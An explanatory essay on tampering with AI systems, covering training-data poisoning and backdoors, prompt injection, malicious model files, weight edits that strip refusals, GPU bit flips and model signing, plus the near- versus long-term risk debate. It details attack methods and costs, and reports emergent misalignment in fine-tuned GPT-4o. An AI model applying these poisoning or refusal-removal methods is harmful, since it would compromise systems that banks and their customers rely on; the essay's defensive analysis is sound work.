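# Protecting AI systems from tampering, and the dispute over near-term and long-term AI risk

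## What tampering with an AI system is, and what near-term and long-term risk mean

Tampering with an AI system means changing its data, model or instructions without permission, so that it no longer does what its owner expects. The system might be a chatbot, a program that screens loan applications or an assistant that reads and answers email. Security engineers have long dealt with altered files and forged messages, but AI adds new difficulties. A language model may act on instructions in almost any text it receives, and its inner workings are numbers that no buyer can usefully inspect for malicious changes.

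Many security practitioners, and many companies that sell AI security, think protecting the AI systems already in use is more urgent than preventing a future AI from causing human extinction. Some of them add that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers. Others reply that the long-term danger is far larger, or that the two concerns do not compete. Part of the dispute is about words, since people on different sides use "security", "safety" and "long-term" in different senses.

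### The parts of an AI system

A bank, for example, might want an assistant to answer customers' questions on its website. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a small financial assistant of this kind, and the bank's would need only a few more parts.

The assistant starts as a large language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes training as two stages: pre-training on an enormous number of books, articles and web pages, then fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples that fit the job. Few banks would pay for the first stage, which costs tens or hundreds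 of millions of dollars. This bank fine-tunes a developer's model on transcripts of its own staff helping customers.

An outsider can tamper with the training data before the bank has heard of the model. Publishers of large datasets may supply a list of web addresses instead of the content, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new material on them. A contractor who handles the bank's transcripts could also plant material, on a smaller scale. Planting harmful examples in training data is called data poisoning. In one experiment that Rescorla cites, 250 examples were enough.

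The model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who can write to where it is stored can edit or replace it. A dishonest supplier can also deliver a model that already contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain word or phrase is in the input. Ordinary software, much of it from third parties, passes messages to and from the model and is open to the attacks that all software faces.

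The system prompt comes next. The bank writes this text, and the software puts it in front of every conversation. It might tell the assistant to be concise and never to recommend an investment. Anyone who can edit even one line of it can change how the assistant behaves for every customer, without retraining the model.

The model cannot learn this week's interest rates from training, so the software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the customer's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Vassilev and colleagues trace a weakness in it to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In the same way, the assistant can follow a sentence hidden in a retrieved page as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.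 The attacker only needs to be able to edit something the assistant will read.

Some assistants also keep notes, called memory, that carry over from one conversation to the next. Once written, a false note (such as "this customer has approved transfers to the following account") affects every later conversation until somebody finds and deletes it.

Finally, the bank gives its assistant tools to look up balances, block cards and perhaps move money. In Rescorla's account, software called a wrapper sends the model the customer's message with a list of the tools and their descriptions. The model produces specially structured text that names a tool. The wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the customer, and the loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. A system that works through a task in this way is an agent. An attacker can alter a tool's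 description, its code or the result it returns, and any of these changes may lead to an unwanted payment.

### What counts as tampering

Security specialists aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *Title 44* of the U.S. Code gives typical definitions. Confidentiality means keeping information within the limits set on who may see it, integrity means guarding it against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. If a bank's AI assistant shows one customer another's balance, the bank has failed to protect confidentiality. If a flood of demanding queries puts the assistant out of action, the bank has lost availability. Tampering is a threat to integrity, as when somebody rewrites the fee schedule so that the assistant quotes the wrong charges. NIST's glossary defines tampering as "an intentional but unauthorized act"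 that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. For an AI system, this means an intentional, unauthorised change to its training data, weights, code, instructions or stored memory.

Several neighbouring problems fall outside this definition, although newspapers and sales brochures often put them under one roof.

Stealing a model's weights is a breach of confidentiality. A thief may break into the server, or may send the model many queries and train an imitation on the answers. Rescorla cites one such campaign, of more than three million exchanges, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The original model keeps working as before, but theft can help an attacker tamper with it later, since anyone who holds the weights can study them for weak points.

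An attacker can also fool a model that nobody has altered. Researchers once made a 3-D printed turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle. Similarly, an attacker could add faint specks to a cheque so that the bank's image reader misreads the amount. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion and class it as an integrity violation, because the attacker forces the system to misperform. Their use of "integrity" is therefore broader than tampering, and a count of integrity attacks would overstate the amount of tampering. Prompt injection is a borderline case. It leaves the weights unchanged, but it counts as tampering because the attacker, without the bank's authorisation, adds to the instructions the assistant acts on.

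Misuse by a legitimate user is also different from tampering. A customer who wants a fraudulent email might get around the assistant's refusals by asking for it as a passage in a novel, a trick that Rescorla describes. This changes nothing that the bank has stored. If the same customer persuaded the assistant to rewrite another person's saved notes, that would be tampering.

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a bank's assistant trained to please customers might learn to tell them that they can afford a loan when they cannot. Even perfect security would not prevent this, because the assistant can learn to do it without anyone tampering with the bank's files.

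The terms "safety" and "security" also differ over misalignment. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent, using the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob. To detect accidental noise, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. This doesn't stop a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect forgery, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. The noise is a safety problem, and the forger is a security problem. A car may be safe in normal driving but open to remote hacking, and a medical system may keep out every intruder but still give biased results.

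In this usage, tampering is a matter of security, while Lin and colleagues place extinction scenarios, in which a very capable system pursues misaligned objectives, under safety. The two categories overlap, since a security breach can cause a safety failure, as when a hijacked car crashes. Usage is also far from settled. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counted malicious use as a safety risk. Two people who argue over whether "AI safety" neglects security may therefore agree about every danger and disagree only about terminology.

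### Two hard cases

The definition depends heavily on the word "unauthorised", and it is fair to ask whose authority counts.

Whether a model counts as tampered with depends on who relies on it and what they agreed to, so it can't be determined by examining the weights alone. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain and run, and fine-tunes it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Rescorla considers this relatively straightforward with current models. The change goes against the wishes of the developer who trained the model to refuse, but it isn't tampering, because the person who made it controls the copy and gets the behavior they expect. Vassilev and colleagues treat such fine-tuning as a way of enabling misuse, which seems right. If the same person then uploads the altered file under the original name, and a bank installs it believing it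 is the developer's own, the bank has a tampered model, even though the file is identical to the one the person runs at home.

A silent update by the developer is harder to classify. Rescorla points out that a remote provider can change its model at will, and could even make it behave differently for particular users. If the developer hosts the bank's assistant, it owns the weights and many contracts permit updates, so under a strict reading of the definition nobody has tampered. But the bank is still running a model it never tested. An update can also do harm without malice. Rescorla recalls that an attempt to make the chatbot Grok less "woke" ended with Grok declaring itself "MechaHitler".

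Whether a vendor's change counts as tampering should depend on what the vendor promised. If it guaranteed a fixed version and then changed it, it has made an unauthorised change to the bank's system, even though it owns the weights. If it made no such promise, the bank has a problem of trust whose effects resemble those of tampering, and the bank may be unable to tell the two apart from the outside.

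### When, how large and how well evidenced

The terms "near-term" and "long-term" cause at least as much confusion. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers use them to describe how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The first two both concern time, so the terms mix three questions about any danger: when the harm would come, how large it would be, and how good the evidence for it is.

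A risk can be near-term in some respects and long-term in others. If an attacker hid a backdoor in a base model on which hundreds of banks had built their assistants, the harm could come next month and be enormous, though people tend to associate enormous harm with the long term. The evidence for this risk is moderate. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning by later users, but those experiments don't document losses at banks. A biased lending system harms applicants today, one at a time, in ways that researchers can document, and Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether such injustices could leave behind an inequality that is very hard to reverse.

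People who confuse these questions end up answering arguments that nobody made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell then pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Andrew Ng has said that he does not worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he does not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His remark raises another question, which is whether anyone can do useful work on a problem about which so little is known.

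The terms "near-term risk" and "long-term risk" are least misleading when they distinguish between the systems that cause the harm. Near-term risk is then harm from AI systems that are in use now or soon will be. Long-term risk is harm, up to human extinction, from more capable systems. "Long-term" here doesn't specify a date, and some people who warn of extinction expect the danger within years.

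### The extinction warning and the two claims against it

The standard extinction warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories that day at more than 350. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories also included Dawn Song, whom the Center described as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy, so the warning does not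 simply divide AI researchers from security researchers.

The sentence includes no date and no explanation of how extinction would happen. It also does not rank extinction above the harms of AI already in use, and the Center said in its press release that addressing those harms is also crucial.

Critics who put deployed systems first make two claims, often together. The priority claim is that securing deployed AI should come before preventing extinction. The distraction claim is that extinction warnings reduce the attention or resources given to present risks. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington combined the two in TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement*, although he was concerned with bias rather than tampering.

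The distraction claim and the priority claim can each be true without the other. Suppose banks pay for security out of their own budgets and charities pay for research on extinction. The warnings about extinction then take nothing from the bank's defences, so the distraction claim is false, but the next pound might still do more good if spent on those defences. Now suppose the warnings do draw regulators away from the bank's troubles. If the danger of extinction is large enough, the regulators are right to shift their attention, and the priority claim is false. Prunkl and Whittlestone report that some researchers on the long-term side think their problems dwarf any near-term concern. The priority claim compares what effort achieves in two places. The distraction claim is about cause and effect, so testing it requires finding out where attention and money went after the warnings and where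 they would have gone without them.

One can also suspect that the near-term danger is the exaggerated one. Companies that sell protection against tampering profit from the fear of it, and it is easier to show that an attack works than to count the people it has hurt. In 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 papers on a preprint site, including instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Rescorla reports this as a case of real-world prompt injection, but adds that it is unclear how effective the attacks were.

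## Poisoned training data

Researchers have measured data poisoning more carefully than most forms of tampering. Some of their results are alarming, but nearly all of them come from laboratories. To succeed against a real product, an attacker has to get enough harmful text into the training set, and its effect has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards. The best-known experiments usually test one of these conditions and assume the other.

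### How a few examples plant a backdoor

A language model learns from text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely in that context. It does this for every document, poisoned or not. If a few hundred documents contain the same odd phrase (the trigger) followed by the same unwanted output, the adjustments add up, and the model learns to produce that output after the trigger.

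Triggers usually work because they are rare. Suppose an attacker wants the bank's assistant to approve any refund when the customer's message contains the words "heron ledger nine". The model learns about refunds from millions of honest documents, but none of them contains that phrase, so none counteracts what the model learns about it from the poisoned data. Because the phrase is rare, the poisoning also barely affects other conversations. The bank could test the assistant on ten thousand ordinary questions and see nothing wrong.

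Adding more clean documents to a training set should not weaken the poison much if those documents never contradict it. But researchers who studied poisoned pre-training used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker 0.1%. On that assumption, the size of a large model's training set would protect it, because 0.1% of so much text is impractical to plant.

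### The 250-document experiments

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions throughout each set, and ran every combination three times to allow for chance.

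Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is very high for random tokens. The team considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

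The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.007% of the smallest training set, which had 6 billion tokens, and 0.00016% of the largest, which had 260 billion. The attack worked about as well on both, although the share was about 43 times smaller in the largest set. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest set would have needed nearly 11,000 for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest set would have taken about 155,000 documents.

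A developer can't rely on the size of the training set for protection. If anything, a larger set helps the attacker, because it draws on more web pages where somebody could plant text, while the number of documents the attacker needs to plant stays the same.

The same pattern held for a subtler behaviour. The team took a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples only when the team packed many of them into one batch, the group of texts that the software processes between two adjustments of the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate adjustments explains this, but they haven't confirmed it.

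Attacking fine-tuning, the stage the bank controls, took fewer poisoned examples. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the total from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent.

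They also poisoned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. The success rate for the switch to German passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A contractor who prepares the bank's transcripts could add 90 poisoned ones in an afternoon. According to a curve they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases, though they caution that other curves would fit too.

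### Harder behaviours and later training

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and the gibberish does little harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading commercial model to steal data.

More complicated behaviours seem to need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, each an attempt to plant a hidden tool call. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which supports Souly and colleagues. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however little clean data there was, and success became common only from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour was no longer hidden.

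The 2025 experiments also tested only models with up to 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are far larger. Testing one of those properly would mean training it from scratch several times, which very few organisations could afford.

I would not expect either gap to reassure a bank much on its own, because a determined attacker can plant more text.

A more serious doubt is whether the effects of poisoning would last through later training. Before release, developers train a model further to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives a realistic version of this training.

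The team did try a simulated version, training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor in Pythia almost vanished, and 50 to 100 such examples weakened the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo considerably. The test favoured the defender because the team knew which behaviour it had planted and trained against it. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose corrective training examples as well.

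Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The poisoning was designed to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server whenever a prompt included a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths might already exist on Anthropic's own computers, without the attacker's help. The largest agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the trigger. It almost never did so on clean prompts.

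Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a software change, worked far better than sample conversations that acted it out, which reached only 3.2%. Even the prose version reached only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads.

A backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but this one required poisoning 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the widely quoted figure of 250, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same rare trigger at the full dose. Each percentage comes from a single training run. A 1.4% success rate might be enough for a criminal with thousands of targets, but people who quote the 250 figure usually mean a much more reliable attack. Hu and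 colleagues also cite the 2025 experiments as evidence that backdoors survive later training, which is hard to reconcile with the simulated test.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. In the experiment with file paths, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and then trained the models on clean conversations. This reduced the shift in preference from 18.6 points to 7.4 in a model of 65 million parameters, and from 19 points to 2.6 in one of 1.3 billion. Perhaps ordinary training removes a general preference more easily than a response to a secret trigger. All of these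 models are small, so extending either trend to a commercial model is guesswork.

### Getting the text into a training set

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues introduced the trick of buying domains that a dataset lists. They called it split-view poisoning because the dataset's compiler and its later users see different things at the same address. They calculated that spending $60 on lapsed domains would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of links to captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

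Their other attack, frontrunning, exploits datasets that copy a site at predictable times. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the site publishes regular snapshots and copies its articles in a known order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot, where it stays even after volunteers correct the live page. Souly and colleagues, citing this work, report that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is vulnerable. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

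Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could poison training data without any such weak point, by posting comments across the web. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on. When they inserted comments into stored copies of those pages, text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments. The filters that developers use to discard poor pages then let through 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying the three figures (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set.

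At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, which is feasible with automated software. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need to try only about 6,300. Both numbers are probably too low, because Graf and colleagues never posted on a live site, where spam filters and moderators might have removed the comments. They also found that advertisements would not work, because their text doesn't reach the archive.

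### The dispute over pro-Kremlin websites

The best-known claim of poisoning outside the laboratory concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, drawn from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read the articles; The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one of the websites had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was targeting chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming".

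In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the site to support the false claim.

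Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search turns up whatever exists. Almost all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that matched Pravda's own stories, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. They also fault NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for lumping together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation.

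The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they look. Only five of the academics' 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and three of the others concerned claims that the press had already widely debunked, so a lower rate is to be expected. On the five shared questions, Pravda sites appeared in 14 of 160 answers, or about 9%. That is well below NewsGuard's 33%, but NewsGuard was measuring how often chatbots repeated a claim, not how often they cited a site. The academics also tested fewer chatbots, on a single day. Their study casts real doubt on the 33% figure, but it is only a partial replication.

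A data void does not rule out deliberate seeding. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot would be sensible to pick subjects that nobody else writes about. Maristany de las Casas (2025) writes in *Talking points* that hostile states may be doing this. According to an article in Lawfare, some failures result from deliberate attempts and others from propaganda that has spread too widely. Alyukov and colleagues concede that somebody may create a void on purpose.

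Neither study can show that the falsehoods came from training data. Chatbots like these can search the web as they answer, and a link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page that way. If so, the text was planted in what the system reads while in use, which calls for different defences. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask the same questions with search turned off, or inspect the training data, which most developers keep private. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that chatbots sometimes repeat the network's stories, mostly on obscure subjects.

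### What data controls stop

The main official advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued that May with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its controls work well against some attacks but barely work against others.

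The agencies begin by asking organisations to log where each piece of data came from and what happened to it, in a signed ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the bank discovers that a contractor was dishonest, it can then find and remove everything that person supplied. But the ledger can't be used to establish whether a source was honest to begin with. For pages crawled from the open web, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. That would stop someone who had bought one lapsed domain, but not 150 websites that copy one another.

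Checksums protect against split-view poisoning. The dataset's maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the item changes, and users discard any download that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted such checks. However, a harmless change, such as resizing a picture, also causes a mismatch. Checksums also can't detect text that was poisoned before the maintainer computed the hash, so a frontrun Wikipedia snapshot passes the check. Those who produce the snapshots can counter this by copying articles in random order, or by holding back recent edits until someone has reviewed them.

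Access control limits who can alter stored data, and digital signatures identify who made each revision. They protect the bank's transcripts from intruders and discourage dishonest staff, but they can't stop an authorised person from adding bad examples. They also don't protect data taken from the public web, which an attacker can alter without touching the developer's computers. They are most useful for fine-tuning sets, which few people need to handle and which a small number of bad examples can spoil.

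Filtering is the main defence for web text, but it lets some poison through. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with natural comments, so they were mostly selecting for page quality. A filter for random tokens should easily catch the gibberish documents, but it would miss poison written as ordinary prose. Some developers use a model to paraphrase web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

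A filter must also be nearly perfect, because the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents to get through. If the filter catches 97% of 10,000 planted documents, the remaining 300 are enough for the gibberish backdoor. The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

Developers can also set aside trusted examples that they have written or checked themselves. Testing the finished model on these examples is a poor way to detect backdoors, because they don't contain the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

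Trusted data may do more good as training material, but the official advice on how to use it looks partly wrong. The agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in the data made little difference when clean and poisoned examples were mixed, but the backdoor almost disappeared when all the clean examples came after the poisoned ones. It therefore makes sense to save trusted data for the end of training, though this is no guarantee, since the agents trained by Hu and colleagues kept their backdoor through a long period of clean training.

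The bank can apply these controls only to its own transcripts. For the underlying model, the agencies advise the bank to ask the supplier for a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. A supplier could sign this in good faith even if its training set contained 250 poisoned documents that nobody had found.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe particular controls. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The bank's loan-scoring model would have to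 comply by December 2027, while an assistant that only answers customers' questions would probably fall outside Article 15.

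## Altered model files and weights

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data can still change the finished model. The bank in the earlier example downloads its model's files, perhaps from Hugging Face, a large public library of open-weight models, and loads them onto a computer it owns or rents. The attacker could alter the files before the bank downloads them, or the weights in memory after it loads them.

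### Hidden code and borrowed names

A model's weights are only numbers, but many model files contain more than weights. Pickle, a format Python programmers have long used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the computer runs them when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that, for example, copy a bank's records while the model works normally.

In *Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform* (2025), the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models it had found on the site. Each one connected the victim's computer to an outside address from which someone could control it. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code but had not marked either model as unsafe. It removed both within a day of hearing about them. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a technique than an active campaign.

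Software usually fetches a model by a name made up of the publisher's account and the model's title. If the publisher deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register it and upload a different model under the same name. Any program that still uses that name will download the new model.

For *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed in their model catalogues. It uploaded models containing its own code under those names, deployed them through the two services, and gained access to the environments in which they ran. The experiment had no victims, since the team attacked only what it had set up itself. It also found thousands of public software projects that were vulnerable to the same attack simply because their owners had trusted a model's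 name.

### Edited weights and missing refusals

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the edited model under the misleading name "EleuterAI", without the h. The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by 0.1%, so a customer who ran that test would have seen nothing wrong.

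Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects outside its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as the opinion that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

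Politicians have worried most about the removal of refusals. In April 2026, researchers from the US Department of Homeland Security briefed the House of Representatives using language models altered in this way. Bluhm (2026), in *The Threat Congress Just Saw Isn't New*, reports that the models produced detailed guidance for mass-casualty scenarios within seconds. Bluhm works for HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI models. He doesn't compare the guidance with what a search engine would have found, so his account is evidence that the refusals were gone, but not of how much the models would have helped an attacker.

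Two years earlier, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had measured the effect in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). In all of them, refusal depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity, which the team could suppress by editing the weights. The edited models scored about as well as the originals on most standard tests, but worse on a test of truthfulness.

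Bluhm writes that this kind of edit works on every attempt and that system instructions can't correct it. The 2024 results are less uniform. Without a system prompt, the edited 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests. With Meta's default safety prompt, the figure was 22.6%. For a Qwen model of similar size, the prompt made almost no difference. A system prompt offers little protection against a malicious user, because anyone who runs the model at home can delete it. A bank that had unknowingly installed an edited copy would still control its own prompt, and might keep some protection.

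### Errors in memory

A graphics processor, or GPU, holds a running model's weights in memory as electrical charges. Intense activity in one row of memory cells can disturb the charges in the next row, flipping a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. A single flipped bit can greatly change a weight because of how computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

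In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto induced eight such bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a GPU for workstations and servers. In their most damaging test, one flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

The attacker's program had to run on the same GPU as the victim's, as it might on a rented machine that several customers share. The A6000 can correct single flipped bits, but its owner has to turn this feature on, and the researchers found that it slows models by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. A classifier that is wrong 99.9% of the time is also easy to notice, so the experiment is better evidence that an attacker could sabotage a model than that one could make the quiet changes a fraudster would want.

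### How a signature exposes a changed weight

Model signing lets a customer check who published a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. It relies on the hash, the short fingerprint that dataset maintainers also use. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. The hash of a file containing only the character 1 begins 6b86b273, and changing the 1 to a 2 gives a hash that begins d4735e3a. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches a given hash.

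Suppose the bank's model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, for a total of 16 gigabytes split equally among four files. The publisher hashes each of these files and the smaller files that hold the model's settings and vocabulary, then lists the hashes in a document called a manifest.

The publisher then signs a hash of the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to create a new signature. The publisher posts the manifest and signature beside the model, and customers get the public key from a source they already trust, such as a certificate in the company's name.

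Before loading the model, the bank's software checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files it received and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest.

Suppose an attacker changes one weight in the third file from 0.125 to 0.25. The file stays the same length, and the assistant would probably answer every question as before. But the file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so the software won't load the model. If the attacker changes the manifest to match, the publisher's signature is no longer valid for it. The attacker could sign the new manifest with a different key, which would produce a valid signature that isn't the publisher's. A customer who checks only that a valid signature is present would accept it, so the bank has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept.

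The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models and verifying the signatures in April 2025, with help from engineers at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. NVIDIA reports that it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. It is much harder to establish how many customers verify those signatures, which offer no protection unless they are checked.

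### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed, but not that the model was sound when it was signed. If a developer unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned documents and then signs the result, every hash matches and the bank loads a model with a backdoor. A dishonest developer could also plant a backdoor on purpose and sign the model. A thief with the developer's private key could sign a backdoored model in the developer's name.

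Signing protects against many of the other threats. If someone adds malicious code to a signed file, its hash changes and the signature no longer matches. Someone who takes over an abandoned account doesn't get the old owner's key, so they can't sign files as that owner. Signing can't help with flipped bits in a GPU, because those errors happen in memory after the files on disk have been verified.

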